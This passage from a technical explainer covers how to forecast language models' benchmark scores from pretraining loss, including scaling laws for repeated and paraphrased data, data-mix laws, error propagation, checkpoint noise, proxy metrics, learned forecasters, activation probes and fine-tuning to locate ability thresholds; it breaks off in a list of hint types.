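If different text moves the curve, repeating or rewriting text when fresh text runs out might move it too. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tested both practices on models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, using up to 30 billion fresh tokens from one corpus, Dolma-3, and up to 120 billion repeated or paraphrased tokens. A small language model wrote the paraphrases as questions, tables, FAQs or mathematical text.

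They plotted the models' average accuracy on five benchmarks, including HellaSwag and the reading test SQuAD, against held-out loss in bits per byte. Runs with fresh, repeated and paraphrased text all fell on a single curve. For tests that were too hard for such small models, including GSM8K and HumanEval, they measured the loss on the correct answers, which also followed a single curve. So a developer that repeats or paraphrases its own corpus can probably keep its old mapping from loss to ability, at least for an average over several benchmarks. This agrees with the results on changing datasets if the mapping depends on the content of the text, since paraphrases of a document keep most of its content.

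The developer still needs to forecast the loss. Qin and colleagues use the standard scaling law but give each repeated or paraphrased token a value η between 0 and 1:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η·D′)^β, where η = (R/r)·(1 − e^(−r/R)) and r = D′/D

D is the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of derived ones. R is the most that derived text can add, as a multiple of the fresh text. If R is 2 and the model trains on its text four extra times, η is 0.43 and the corpus is worth 2.73 times its actual size. With the same R, more passes can never make the corpus worth more than three times its size. The fitted R shrinks as models grow and as they get more fresh tokens per parameter, so repetition helps large models less, as in Bryant and Liu's law.

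Forecasting the loss this way worked less well than mapping it to scores. When the researchers fitted the law only to models with 14 million and 30 million parameters, its predictions for models with 60 million to 600 million parameters had a typical error of about 8%. On a loss of 2.5, that is 0.2 nats, which is more than the gain from a full cooldown in Yano and colleagues' runs.

### How far the architecture tests reach

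There is less evidence about architectures for larger models. Lourie and colleagues tested many small designs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained Llama and Mamba models with about 420 million parameters and also included some larger published models. By the standard rule, the largest runs they did themselves took about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Marin's current run should take about 120,000 times as much. The gap may well be larger for the most capable commercial models, but most of their developers don't publish their sizes.

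Mixture-of-experts models need a separate test because their parameters specialise. At the same average loss, they could be better than a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) on some kinds of text and worse on others. A direct test would train both kinds of model on the same text and compare their benchmark scores at equal loss. Neither the Llama and Mamba comparison nor the study of small designs did this. Marin's earlier mixture-of-experts run showed that a ladder can predict such a model's loss, but it did not show that an old mapping from loss to scores still works.

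*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (Li, Gu and Zhang, 2026), a study of data mixes, includes the largest mixture-of-experts test here. All its models share a design based on DeepSeek-V3, so it tests changes in data and size but not in architecture. The largest model has 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active for any one token. Marin's current run has about ten times as many parameters and 19 times as many active ones.

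### Several losses in place of one

Two models can have the same average loss but score differently on a benchmark. Suppose one has a loss of 2.40 on web pages and 1.50 on code, and the other has 2.30 and 1.60. On a text that is half web pages and half code, both have a loss of 1.95. If a programming test depends only on the code loss, with k = 5 and a halfway point of 1.55, the first model scores 56% of the way from chance to the ceiling and the second 44%. A mapping that takes the two losses separately can predict this difference.

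Li and colleagues use such a mapping, a logistic curve with many inputs:

accuracy = C + A / (1 + exp(k₁L₁ + k₂L₂ + … + B))

Each L is the loss on a different held-out text, and each benchmark has its own weights k. The researchers say an accurate fit needs more than 200 held-out texts. For 14 benchmarks, they fitted the curve to 80 checkpoints and tested it on 20 others.

A curve with more than 200 weights can fit 80 data points exactly, so only the other 20 can test its predictions. Those 20 came from the same collection of checkpoints, so predicting them is easier than forecasting a larger model or an unfamiliar data mix. The paper only graphs the errors and calls them low, so a forecaster can't get a margin of error from it.

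The mapping still needs a forecast of the losses for each data mix and model size. The researchers treat training as dividing a model's capacity among a few hidden topics. At the best division, moving a little capacity from one topic to another would not improve the average loss. Suppose there are two equally difficult topics, and the loss on each falls with the capacity it gets to the power 0.3. A topic that makes up 10% of the mix gets about 16% of the capacity, and one that makes up 30% gets about 34%. Rarer topics therefore get more than their share. The approximate solution is the capacity-aware mixture law:

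loss = C + Σ Kᵢ / (sᵢ^αᵢ × M^βᵢ), summed over the topics i

M is the model's size, sᵢ is the share of topic i in the mix, and the other letters are fitted constants. Because each topic has its own exponents, the best mix can change with size. In the experiments, larger models benefited from more reference text and less mathematics and code.

They fitted the law to models with up to 7 billion parameters, 150 million of them active, and used it to choose the data mix for the final 20 billion tokens of the 55-billion-parameter model. These are the benchmark scores of models trained on the mixes that different methods chose:

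| How the researchers chose the mix | Weighted average of seven benchmarks | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of many recipes tried on the large model | 49.6 | 65.2 | 32.5 | 35.4 |
| Best mix for small models | 51.4 | 67.4 | 33.6 | 45.0 |
| Data Mixing Law, an earlier formula | 51.9 | 69.6 | 39.3 | 35.3 |
| SODM, an earlier formula that includes model size | 52.6 | 70.5 | 39.9 | 42.1 |
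| Capacity-aware mixture law | 53.2 | 69.3 | 37.2 | 45.1 |

The new law beats SODM by about half a point, and nearly all of that comes from HumanEval. That test has only 164 problems, so a score near 45% has a standard error of almost 4 points, more than the 3-point difference between the two models. The result supports considering size when choosing a mix more strongly than it supports this particular formula as the best.

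It also covers only modest changes. Each mix in the fit raised or lowered the share of one of five kinds of text by a fifth of its usual value, and only in the final phase of training. A developer who switched to a new source of text, or raised the share of mathematics tenfold late in a run, as some developers discussed earlier did, would be outside the tested range.

### What to refit

Sometimes only one of the forecast's two steps needs refitting. A new architecture changes how much compute a model needs to reach a given loss, but may leave the relation between loss and scores almost unchanged. New data can change both.

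| Change | Law from compute to loss | Mapping from loss to scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Refit, with losses in bits per byte on one fixed text | Keep at first, in bits per byte, but check each benchmark |
| Architecture, same text | Refit | Keep after checking a few models; uncertain when switching to mixture-of-experts |
| Repeats or paraphrases of the same text | Add a term for derived tokens | Keep for averages over several benchmarks |
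| New data mix | Refit, or translate the old law with a few new runs | Refit, or use losses on several kinds of text |

A developer can check an old mapping by training several small models with the new recipe and plotting their scores against the old curve. Lourie and colleagues point out that running a few benchmarks takes much less compute than pretraining. But, as with loss thresholds, this check doesn't cover losses lower than the small models reach.

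## How much does a small error in predicted loss matter for predicted accuracy?

A small error in predicted loss causes an error in predicted accuracy roughly equal to the loss error times the slope of the mapping from loss to accuracy.

### The slope rule

Over a short enough stretch, any smooth curve is nearly a straight line. If the actual loss differs from the predicted loss by ΔL, the actual accuracy therefore differs from the predicted accuracy by about

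ΔA ≈ A′(L) × ΔL

Here A′(L) is the slope of the mapping at the predicted loss, meaning the change in accuracy per nat. For the logistic curve, A(L) = c + (a − c)·σ(k(L₀ − L)), the slope follows from the fact that the derivative of σ is σ·(1 − σ):

A′(L) = −k·(a − c)·σ·(1 − σ)

The minus sign is there because accuracy falls as loss rises. The product σ·(1 − σ) is largest when σ is one half, so the curve is steepest at L₀, where the slope has magnitude k(a − c)/4.

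Take an illustrative benchmark with c = 0.25, a = 0.95, k = 12 per nat and L₀ = 2.0. These constants are invented, and they make a fairly steep curve. At the midpoint the slope is 12 × 0.70 / 4, or 2.1 per nat, so each 0.01 nats is worth 2.1 points of accuracy. The rule gives these errors at other losses:

| Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy | Effect of a 0.004-nat error | Effect of a 0.04-nat error |
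|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 26.9% | 0.1 points | 0.9 points |
| 2.2 | 30.8% | 0.3 points | 2.6 points |
| 2.1 | 41.2% | 0.6 points | 6.0 points |
| 2.0 | 60.0% | 0.8 points | 8.4 points |
| 1.9 | 78.8% | 0.6 points | 6.0 points |
| 1.8 | 89.2% | 0.3 points | 2.6 points |

At a loss of 2.0, the two errors are 0.2% and 2% of the loss. An error of 0.2%, like that of Marin's Delphi forecast, would shift predicted accuracy by less than a point even on the steepest part of this curve, while an error of 1% there would shift it by about 4 points. The two example power laws that agreed closely for the first tenth of a run ended at losses of 2.000 and 1.948, which correspond to accuracies of 60.0% and 70.6% on this benchmark.

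The rule works only for small errors. Suppose the predicted loss is 2.3, where the model scores barely above chance, and the actual loss is 2.1. The rule gives a gain of 4.3 points, but the actual gain is 14.3 because the curve steepens as the loss falls. If the actual loss were 2.5 instead, the score would be only 1.7 points lower than predicted. So when the predicted score is near chance, the large errors are mostly underestimates, and the slope at the predicted loss understates their size.

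### Why late training is the hard case

Late in a large run the loss falls slowly, but even a small drop may still raise the benchmark score a lot. Suppose the loss is 0.5 nats above its floor, and this gap shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.2. Doubling the compute multiplies the gap by 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, so the loss falls by 0.065 nats. On the illustrative benchmark, starting from a loss of 2.0, that drop would add 13 points.

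It helps to express the forecast error as compute. An error of δ when the gap is g corresponds to misjudging the compute by a factor of

(1 − δ/g)^(−1/α)

where α is the exponent, here 0.2. With g = 0.5, a forecast that is 0.04 nats too high is as far off as if the forecaster had left out a third of the run's compute. An error of 0.01 corresponds to a factor of 1.1.

### Answers that are many tokens long

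As with the exponential law, if one wrong token spoils an answer of n tokens, such as a program or a proof, the chance of success is exp(−nℓ), where ℓ is now the average loss per token on the answer. An error of δ in ℓ changes the predicted success rate by a factor of exp(nδ). For a 100-token answer, an error of 0.01 changes it by a factor of e, about 2.7. If the forecaster expects ℓ to be 0.02, the predicted success rate is 13.5%, but the actual rate would be 36.8% if ℓ turned out to be 0.01 and 5.0% if it turned out to be 0.03.

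Real tasks are usually more forgiving than this. A model can word a solution differently or correct an earlier mistake, so these tasks probably behave as if n were smaller than the number of tokens. When success is rare, though, a difference of a fraction of a percentage point can be a large relative change. If the success rate rises from 0.1% to 0.27%, someone who can make 100 independent attempts goes from a 10% chance of at least one success to a 24% chance. That matters for a developer who wants to rule out a harmful ability.

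### The rule against a published ladder

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the error of the predicted loss, the error of the mapping when given the actual loss, and the total error when the two steps are chained. It also includes the fitted curves, so the slope rule can be checked. The loss here is the loss on the correct answers, in bits per byte, and the target is the model with 7 billion parameters. The slopes and the fourth column come from applying the rule to the published curves.

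| Benchmark | Error in predicted loss | Slope (points per 0.01 bits per byte) | Slope × loss error (points) | Mapping error (points) | Published total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 0.9 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 0.4 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
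| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 0.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 8.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 1.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 10.4 |

In every row, the total is within 0.3 points of either the sum or the difference of the two errors. It has to be one or the other, depending on whether the errors have the same sign, so the match tests only the straight-line approximation, which holds up well even for loss errors above 10%.

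Some of the good forecasts in the table also warrant caution, because a small final error can come from larger errors that cancel. On HellaSwag, the loss error and the mapping error were both small. On Social IQa, a test about everyday social situations, the predicted loss was too high, which lowered the predicted accuracy by 3.8 points, but the mapping then raised it by 2.8, leaving the forecast 1.2 points off. CommonsenseQA had a much larger loss error than ARC-Challenge, but that error changed the predicted accuracy by fewer points because its accuracy curve was shallower.

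Bhagia and colleagues also tried a loss that accounts for the wrong options, which made the mapping from loss to accuracy extremely steep. On PIQA, which has two options per question, a model that guesses has a loss of 0.69 and a model with 83% accuracy has a loss of 0.65. For their 13-billion-parameter model, a 0.6% error in predicted loss became a 2.9% error in predicted accuracy, although the mapping alone was only 0.9% off.

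The gap between the error in loss and the error in score can be larger on benchmarks that require written answers. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) used the same two-step method to predict the scores of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on 30 benchmarks. On GSM8K, the loss forecast was off by 5.9% and the score forecast by 20.6%, or 7.5 points. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the loss forecast was off by only 0.5% but the score forecast by 11.6%. On trivia questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the loss forecast was off by 18.5% but the score forecast by only 0.7%. An accurate loss forecast is therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary for an accurate score forecast.

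### Errors in the mapping and the threshold

The constants in the mapping from loss to accuracy are also uncertain, and errors in them affect different parts of the curve. The logistic curve depends on the loss only through L₀ − L, so an error of 0.02 in L₀ changes the predicted accuracy by the same amount as an error of 0.02 in the loss. An error in k has no effect at the midpoint and more effect between the midpoint and the flat ends of the curve. An error in the ceiling a matters most for high scores, which small models rarely reach. Bhagia and colleagues dealt with this by adding an artificial data point to every fit, with a loss of 0 and an accuracy of 100%. That kept the fits from breaking down on noisy data, but it makes the ceiling in their curves largely an assumption.

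If an ability has a loss threshold, uncertainty about where the threshold lies adds further error. Suppose a forecaster predicts a final loss of 2.18 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and estimates the threshold at 2.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The gap between them is 0.02, with a standard deviation of √(0.03² + 0.02²), or about 0.036, so the model has about a 71% chance of finishing below the threshold.

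The effect of that 71% on the predicted score depends on how scores change as loss falls below the threshold. In Du and colleagues' models, scores rose gradually from chance, so a model that has just crossed the threshold scores little better than one that hasn't. If an ability appears abruptly, the model could score either near chance or well above it, and averaging the two would give a score it probably won't get.

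### Scores that swing between checkpoints

Even a perfect forecast of the loss and a perfect mapping would miss the finished model's score by some margin, because scores go up and down from one checkpoint to the next. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, measured these swings in seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, which trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. They saved a checkpoint every few hundred to a thousand steps and tested each on nine categories of task. These are some of the results for the largest model over the last fifth of its checkpoints:

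| Task category | Average score | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 50.7 | 2.9 |
| Entity linking (working out what a name refers to) | 40.3 | 2.5 |
| Exam questions | 54.7 | 2.1 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 62.5 | 1.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 82.0 | 1.7 |
| Question answering | 57.9 | 1.2 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 26.1 | 0.5 |
| Overall score | 47.7 | 0.6 |

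The overall score is steadier than most of the category scores because their swings partly cancel. The standard deviations probably overstate the noise a little, since they also include any steady improvement over that part of the run. But even half the swing on multiple-choice questions would be larger than some of the forecast errors in the ladder table.

Nishida and colleagues found that larger models were not consistently steadier. Heineman and colleagues' mathematics results are consistent with this when the variation is measured in points. Over the last 30 checkpoints of the OLMo 2 models, the standard deviation on GSM8K was 5.3% of the score at 7 billion parameters, 3.7% at 13 billion and 2.4% at 32 billion. The percentage fell because the larger models scored much higher. Multiplying each percentage by the model's score at the end of pretraining (24.1, 37.3 and 56.2) gives about 1.3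 or 1.4 points at all three sizes.

These swings barely show in the loss because it averages over every token. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, took a checkpoint of a 77-million-parameter model, changed the weights of one copy by about one part in 100,000, and trained the changed and unchanged copies on the same batches for 200 steps. The two copies gave different answers to 28 of 200 PIQA questions, yet both scored 56.0% and their losses were nearly the same. Each question has two options, so each copy was right on 14 of those 28.

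Liu and colleagues explain that most of the changed answers were ones where the model gave two options almost equal probability, so a tiny change reversed its choice but barely moved the loss. Long answers change more easily because one different token alters the text that every later token builds on. Only 0.8% of the copies' longer outputs stayed identical. The effect depended heavily on the checkpoint. The same change at step 4,000 instead of step 2,000 altered none of the 200 answers. The effect was also much weaker in a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo model, where accuracy changed by less than 0.75 points on average.

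If a fraction f of the answers on a two-option test of N questions changes between two checkpoints, and each change is independent and equally likely to help or hurt, the net change in accuracy has a standard deviation of √(f/N). With f = 0.14, that is 2.6 percentage points for 200 questions and 0.4 for 10,000, so larger tests should be steadier. But Heineman and colleagues found that a test of about 30,000 questions, which a language model had written from Wikipedia articles, was noisier than a 300-question sample of ARC-Easy, so the answers on the larger test must tend to change in groups.

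Training a model again produces similar differences:

- *Data at the end of the run.* *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter run whose developers repeated the last 10% three times on different text. CommonsenseQA scores ranged from 63.1 to 64.8, but the average of ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points.
- *Starting weights and data order.* In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model's average score was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 in three runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports much larger differences on single benchmarks between eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, although HellaSwag stayed fairly stable.
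- *The loss itself.* *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives a standard deviation of 0.008 nats between runs of a 300-million-parameter model on only 200 million tokens. At the midpoint of the illustrative curve, 0.008 nats is worth 1.7 points.

A forecaster can't retrain a large model to measure this spread, but may be able to get a rough estimate from the run's own recent checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks whose scores varied most between these runs also varied most between the last checkpoints of a single run. Benchmarks with noisier scores also had larger forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.65 across the 30 benchmarks.

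Averaging across checkpoints reduces the noise. When Nishida and colleagues averaged the weights of neighbouring checkpoints, the standard deviation of the 13-billion-parameter model's overall score fell from 0.6 to about 0.4 points. Heineman and colleagues instead averaged the scores of the last five checkpoints of each small model in the ladder, which improved the forecast on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. The forecast error fell from 7.5 to 3.9 points on GSM8K but rose from 27 to 84 points on one harder variant, so averaging does not reliably help when the small models can barely do the task.

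### One interval from all the errors

A forecaster can combine these errors by simulation, which also avoids relying on the straight-line approximation:

1. Draw a final loss. One way is to refit the loss curve or scaling law to a random resample of the data and read off its prediction. The fitted constants from one refit have to stay together, because errors in the floor and in the other constants partly cancel.
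2. Draw a mapping from loss to accuracy by refitting it to a random resample of earlier models. The resampling should pick whole runs, since neighbouring checkpoints of one run are too alike to count as separate evidence.
3. If the ability may have a threshold, draw its position, and set the score to chance if the loss is above it.
4. Calculate the accuracy and add a random swing, with the standard deviation seen between recent checkpoints.
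5. Repeat this 10,000 times. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results is a 90% interval.

Take the illustrative benchmark again, with a predicted loss of 2.00 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The loss error alone gives a 90% interval of 53% to 67%. A standard deviation of 0.015 in L₀ widens it to between 51.5% and 68.5%, and checkpoint swings of 1.5 points barely change that, giving roughly 51% to 69%. Independent errors add as squares, so the largest one dominates:

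standard deviation of accuracy ≈ √(4.2² + 3.15² + 1.5²) ≈ 5.5 points

The first two numbers are the errors of 0.02 and 0.015, each multiplied by the slope of 2.1. Here, a better loss forecast would help far more than benchmark scores that vary less between checkpoints. If the predicted loss is 2.20 and the errors are the same, the interval is only about 28% to 35%, and the swings between checkpoints matter about as much as the loss and mapping errors together.

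*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) builds intervals in a similar way for models not yet tested on a benchmark. It draws the fitted constants from their estimated distribution, then draws a value for the underlying ability of the model's family. One example uses scores from Qwen 2 models with fewer than 8 billion parameters to put an interval around the MMLU score of another model in the family.

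An interval like this covers only the errors that go into it. Drawing the errors independently is only valid if they are unrelated, but poorly tuned small models could distort both the loss forecast and the mapping, which would make the interval too narrow. The scatter of the data around one fitted law can't replace the first step either, because it misses the divergence between fits that Lourie and colleagues found far from the data. A forecaster who isn't sure of the curve's shape should also draw from several shapes.

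The best way to check a forecast interval is to run the whole procedure on finished runs and count how often the actual score falls inside it. For a 90% interval, about 18 of 20 scores should fall inside, and if only 12 do, the forecaster needs to widen it. These tests have to extrapolate as far as the real forecast does, because an interval that is wide enough for a small extrapolation may be too narrow for a large one. When Bhagia and colleagues used the same ladder for the OLMo 2 models, the errors were larger overall for the model with 32 billion parameters than for those with 7 and 13 billion.

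## Can other signals from a checkpoint predict better than average loss?

A forecaster who knew the final loss exactly could still get the score wrong, because average loss gives every token equal weight, even if only a few matter for the task. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, ten of which are the results of calculations. One model has an average loss of 2.40 on the ordinary tokens and 1.00 on the ten results, while another has 2.38 on the ordinary tokens and 3.00 on the results. Both average about 2.386 over the whole text, but the first model gives a typical result a probability of about 37% and the second about 5%.

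Splitting the loss by type of text, as in the mapping with many held-out texts, recovers some of the information lost in the average. Other researchers have looked at single tokens, past scores or the model's internal activations. Still others make the task easier until a weak checkpoint starts to succeed at it.

### Comparing a model with an expert's solution

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, start with a worked solution to a benchmark problem, written by a person or a stronger model. They run the checkpoint over the problem and solution and, before each token of the solution, record the probabilities it gives to every possible next token. This takes one pass over the text because the checkpoint doesn't generate anything. They use only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution.

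At every token they compute ten statistics, which include the loss, whether the expert's token is among the model's five likeliest, and the entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability. They average each statistic m over the solution with one of eight sets of weights w:

proxy metric = Σ wₜ·mₜ / Σ wₜ, summed over the tokens t

Some weights favour rare tokens, and others favour tokens where the model is unsure. Suppose a model's top guess matches the expert at two common words and misses a technical term. The plain average is 67%, but the weighted average is 18% if the weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Combining ten statistics with eight weightings gives 80 proxy metrics.

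The researchers first ranked 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks. They used four of the benchmarks and a sample of the models to learn how to combine the 80 metrics, then used that combination to rank all the models on the other two benchmarks. The average Spearman correlation with the true ranking was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the best single metric and 0.36 for loss on general web text. These models had been through post-training, which probably weakens the relationship between web-text loss and ability, so the advantage over loss may be smaller among checkpoints of one pretraining run.

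They then compared separate runs on 25 different training corpora. For each pair of corpora, they used models with 4 to 90 million parameters to predict which would produce the better one-billion-parameter model. The best proxy metric was right for more than 85% of the pairs and used about 1/100,000 of the larger model's compute. Ranking the corpora by the small models' benchmark scores took about 10,000 times as much compute as the proxy metric to reach the same accuracy.

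The test closest to forecasting a live run used checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. Patel and colleagues fitted curves from each signal to accuracy on the first 80,000 steps and evaluated them at the last checkpoint, 1.4 million steps in. These are the errors in points of accuracy:

| Benchmark | Proxy metric | Average loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
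| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy-metric method halved the average error but was the best predictor on only five of the ten benchmarks. It picks a different metric for each benchmark, based on how well the metric extrapolates within the early checkpoints, and the researchers did not check how sensitive the results are to the details of that choice. The evidence comes from one training run of one model, which was not a mixture-of-experts model.

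A forecast made during training also needs an estimate of the proxy metric's final value. Patel and colleagues extrapolated that value separately, using the first 350,000 steps to predict it at about four times the compute. On six reasoning benchmarks, the average error was 3% of the metric's range over the run.

Patel (2026), in *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be*, explains why such a signal might change early. A model that can't solve a hard mathematics problem may still give high probability to some of the crucial steps when given the earlier ones. But converting the signal into a predicted score requires fitting a curve, which requires early benchmark scores that have begun to change. On the hard reasoning benchmarks, the researchers forecast only the proxy metrics, not the scores. If every checkpoint fails a task, a proxy metric can show that the model is getting closer to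 the expert's solution, but it can't predict when the model will start to succeed.

### A network trained on other runs

Every mapping described so far assumes a shape for the curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to predict a run's later scores from its earlier ones. Its input includes past scores and the amount of training between them. For example, it might receive scores of 50% and 60%, one unit of compute apart, and predict the score five units later. It also receives the individual probabilities that the latest checkpoint gave to 256,000 tokens of held-out text, rather than their average. To handle models with different tokenizers, Hu and colleagues split the text at spaces and combine the probabilities of the pieces of each word.

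Hu and colleagues trained NeuNeu, which has 19.5 million parameters, on 144 public training runs covering 24 datasets and six model sizes from 90 million to one billion parameters. They then gave it the first 20% of each held-out run and compared its forecasts for the other 80% with the actual scores. Its average error over 66 multiple-choice tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that predict accuracy from loss. The logistic curves had an advantage, because the researchers gave them the true later losses, which a forecaster in the middle of a run would have to predict.

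A version of NeuNeu that received only past scores achieved about 90% of the full version's reduction in error, and the token probabilities added the remaining 10%. Adding the average loss did not help. A forecaster who has early benchmark scores should therefore use them, and can expect a modest further gain from the token probabilities.

Some test runs used new random seeds or a new dataset. Others came from model families not used in training, including Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that is only partly a transformer. On these families, the logistic curves' error was about four times as high as on new seeds, and NeuNeu's lead was widest. NeuNeu also stayed accurate on 13 tasks left out of its training, although its input included the early scores on those tasks.

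NeuNeu predicts a range for the final score as well as a single value. Its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the actual scores, close to the target. It correctly predicted which of two partly trained models would finish with the higher score in 76.6% of comparisons, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves.

An average error over the last 80% of a run includes many forecasts of the near future, which are easier than forecasts of the final score. All the tasks were classification tasks, so the results don't apply directly to written mathematics or code. NeuNeu could in principle predict an ability that a run has not yet shown, if the same jump had occurred in the runs it learned from. But the models in those runs had at most one billion parameters, so the runs include no examples of jumps that only larger models make.

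The method takes little compute. The network makes a forecast in a few seconds on a laptop, and collecting the token probabilities only requires saving the losses before averaging them. Running the benchmarks on the early checkpoints takes the most compute.

### Probes of a checkpoint's activations

Benchmarks with written answers are slow to run because the model has to generate every token. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) replace most of that generation with a probe, a small network that uses the model's internal activations as it processes a question to estimate the probability that the model would answer correctly. To train the probe, they have a checkpoint answer thousands of questions eight times each and use the share of correct answers to each question as the target.

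The probe's score, AUROC, is the chance that it gives a higher estimate to a random question the checkpoint usually gets right than to a random one it usually gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. On a checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 at step 800,000, the best probe averaged 0.79 over six benchmarks, against 0.58 for an estimate based on loss.

A probe trained at step 200,000 still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the final checkpoint, more than a million steps later. On the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, a probe trained at step 400,000 had an AUROC of 0.74 on the last checkpoint, at step 2,627,000. So a developer can train the probe once and use it for the rest of the run, which cuts the time for each later evaluation from 0.78 hours to 0.05.

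The probe needs the final checkpoint's activations to estimate that checkpoint's score. It is therefore a faster way to test an existing checkpoint, not a forecast, although the paper describes it as an earlier probe predicting later performance. More frequent scores from the probe could help a forecaster fit a curve, provided they are accurate.

A second test gives some reason for doubt about that. The researchers damaged the OLMo 3 checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights and compared its actual average score with the probe's estimate:

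| Checkpoint | Actual average score | Probe's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.8 | 51.6 |
| Noise at 10% of typical weight size | 45.9 | 50.4 |
| Noise at 20% of typical weight size | 29.2 | 45.6 |

The score fell by 20.5 points, but the probe's estimate fell by only 6. The probe's AUROC on the badly damaged checkpoint still stayed above 0.75. A high AUROC means that the probe can tell easier questions from harder ones, which it can do even when its estimate of the overall level is far off. The researchers present the probe as a warning signal for serious damage that takes little compute. The probe also can't be trained on a checkpoint that gets every question wrong, so it can't detect an ability before the model shows it.

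Signals like these may be more useful for spotting a failing run than for predicting scores. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) trained 23,788 small image classifiers for 15 passes through the data each. They tried to predict each run's outcome from its settings and early readings, including loss, training accuracy, weight growth and gradient noise. They recommend using such predictions to guide compute allocation, not to stop runs automatically. Results from such small image classifiers may not apply to a language model like Marin's, which broke down after 80,000 steps.

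### Fine-tuning to find a threshold

Proxy metrics, NeuNeu and probes all need a checkpoint that has some success at the task, or earlier runs that did. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed an early solution for the pre-threshold case, where every available model scores at chance. They fine-tuned weak models on examples of the task and found that the ability then appeared at a higher loss, meaning in a less capable model. Using more examples raised that loss further.

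They describe accuracy with a flat line that bends upwards at a threshold E:

accuracy = B + A·max(E − L, 0)

L is the pretraining loss, B is the score at chance and A is the slope after the bend. The threshold depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k·(ln D)^α + C

A, B, k, α and C are fitted constants. The forecaster fine-tunes checkpoints on different amounts of data, fits both formulas together, and then sets D to the small number of examples a prompt would contain. The result is the loss at which a model should begin to do the task without fine-tuning.

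If k is 0.05, α is 1 and C is 2.0, the ability appears at a loss of 2.35 with 1,000 fine-tuning examples, 2.23 with 100, and 2.08 with the five examples in an ordinary prompt. A developer whose latest checkpoint has a loss of 2.20 would get only chance scores from prompting, but could find the first two thresholds by fine-tuning and extrapolate to the third.

Snell and colleagues tested this on checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model family with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Models of different sizes with the same loss behaved alike even after fine-tuning, so the researchers concluded that checkpoints from one run work as well as separate models. A developer could therefore apply the method to a single unfinished run. On MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and the grammar test CoLA, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the actual one, and often much closer. In some cases, the method worked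 using models trained with a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear.

However, an error of 0.1 nats is not small. In the previous section's example, where the loss is 0.5 nats above its floor and that gap shrinks as compute to the power −0.2, it is equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of three. The researchers also picked tasks they already knew larger models had learned. Forecasters wouldn't know this about an ability nobody has yet seen, and the formula would always return a threshold, even if the developer's models were never going to reach it. The method takes many fine-tuning runs and a training set for the task, which might be hard to collect or unwise to use if the ability is dangerous.

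### Giving the model part of the answer

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the benchmark easier and leave the model's weights alone. They give the model a hint of adjustable strength H, where H = 0 is the original test. They tried three kinds:

- **Truncation** puts the first part of a correct solution in the prompt. With H = 0.4, the model sees the first 40% of it.
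- **Masking** shows the whole length of the solution but hides a random selection of words. With H = 0.4, 40% of the words are visible.
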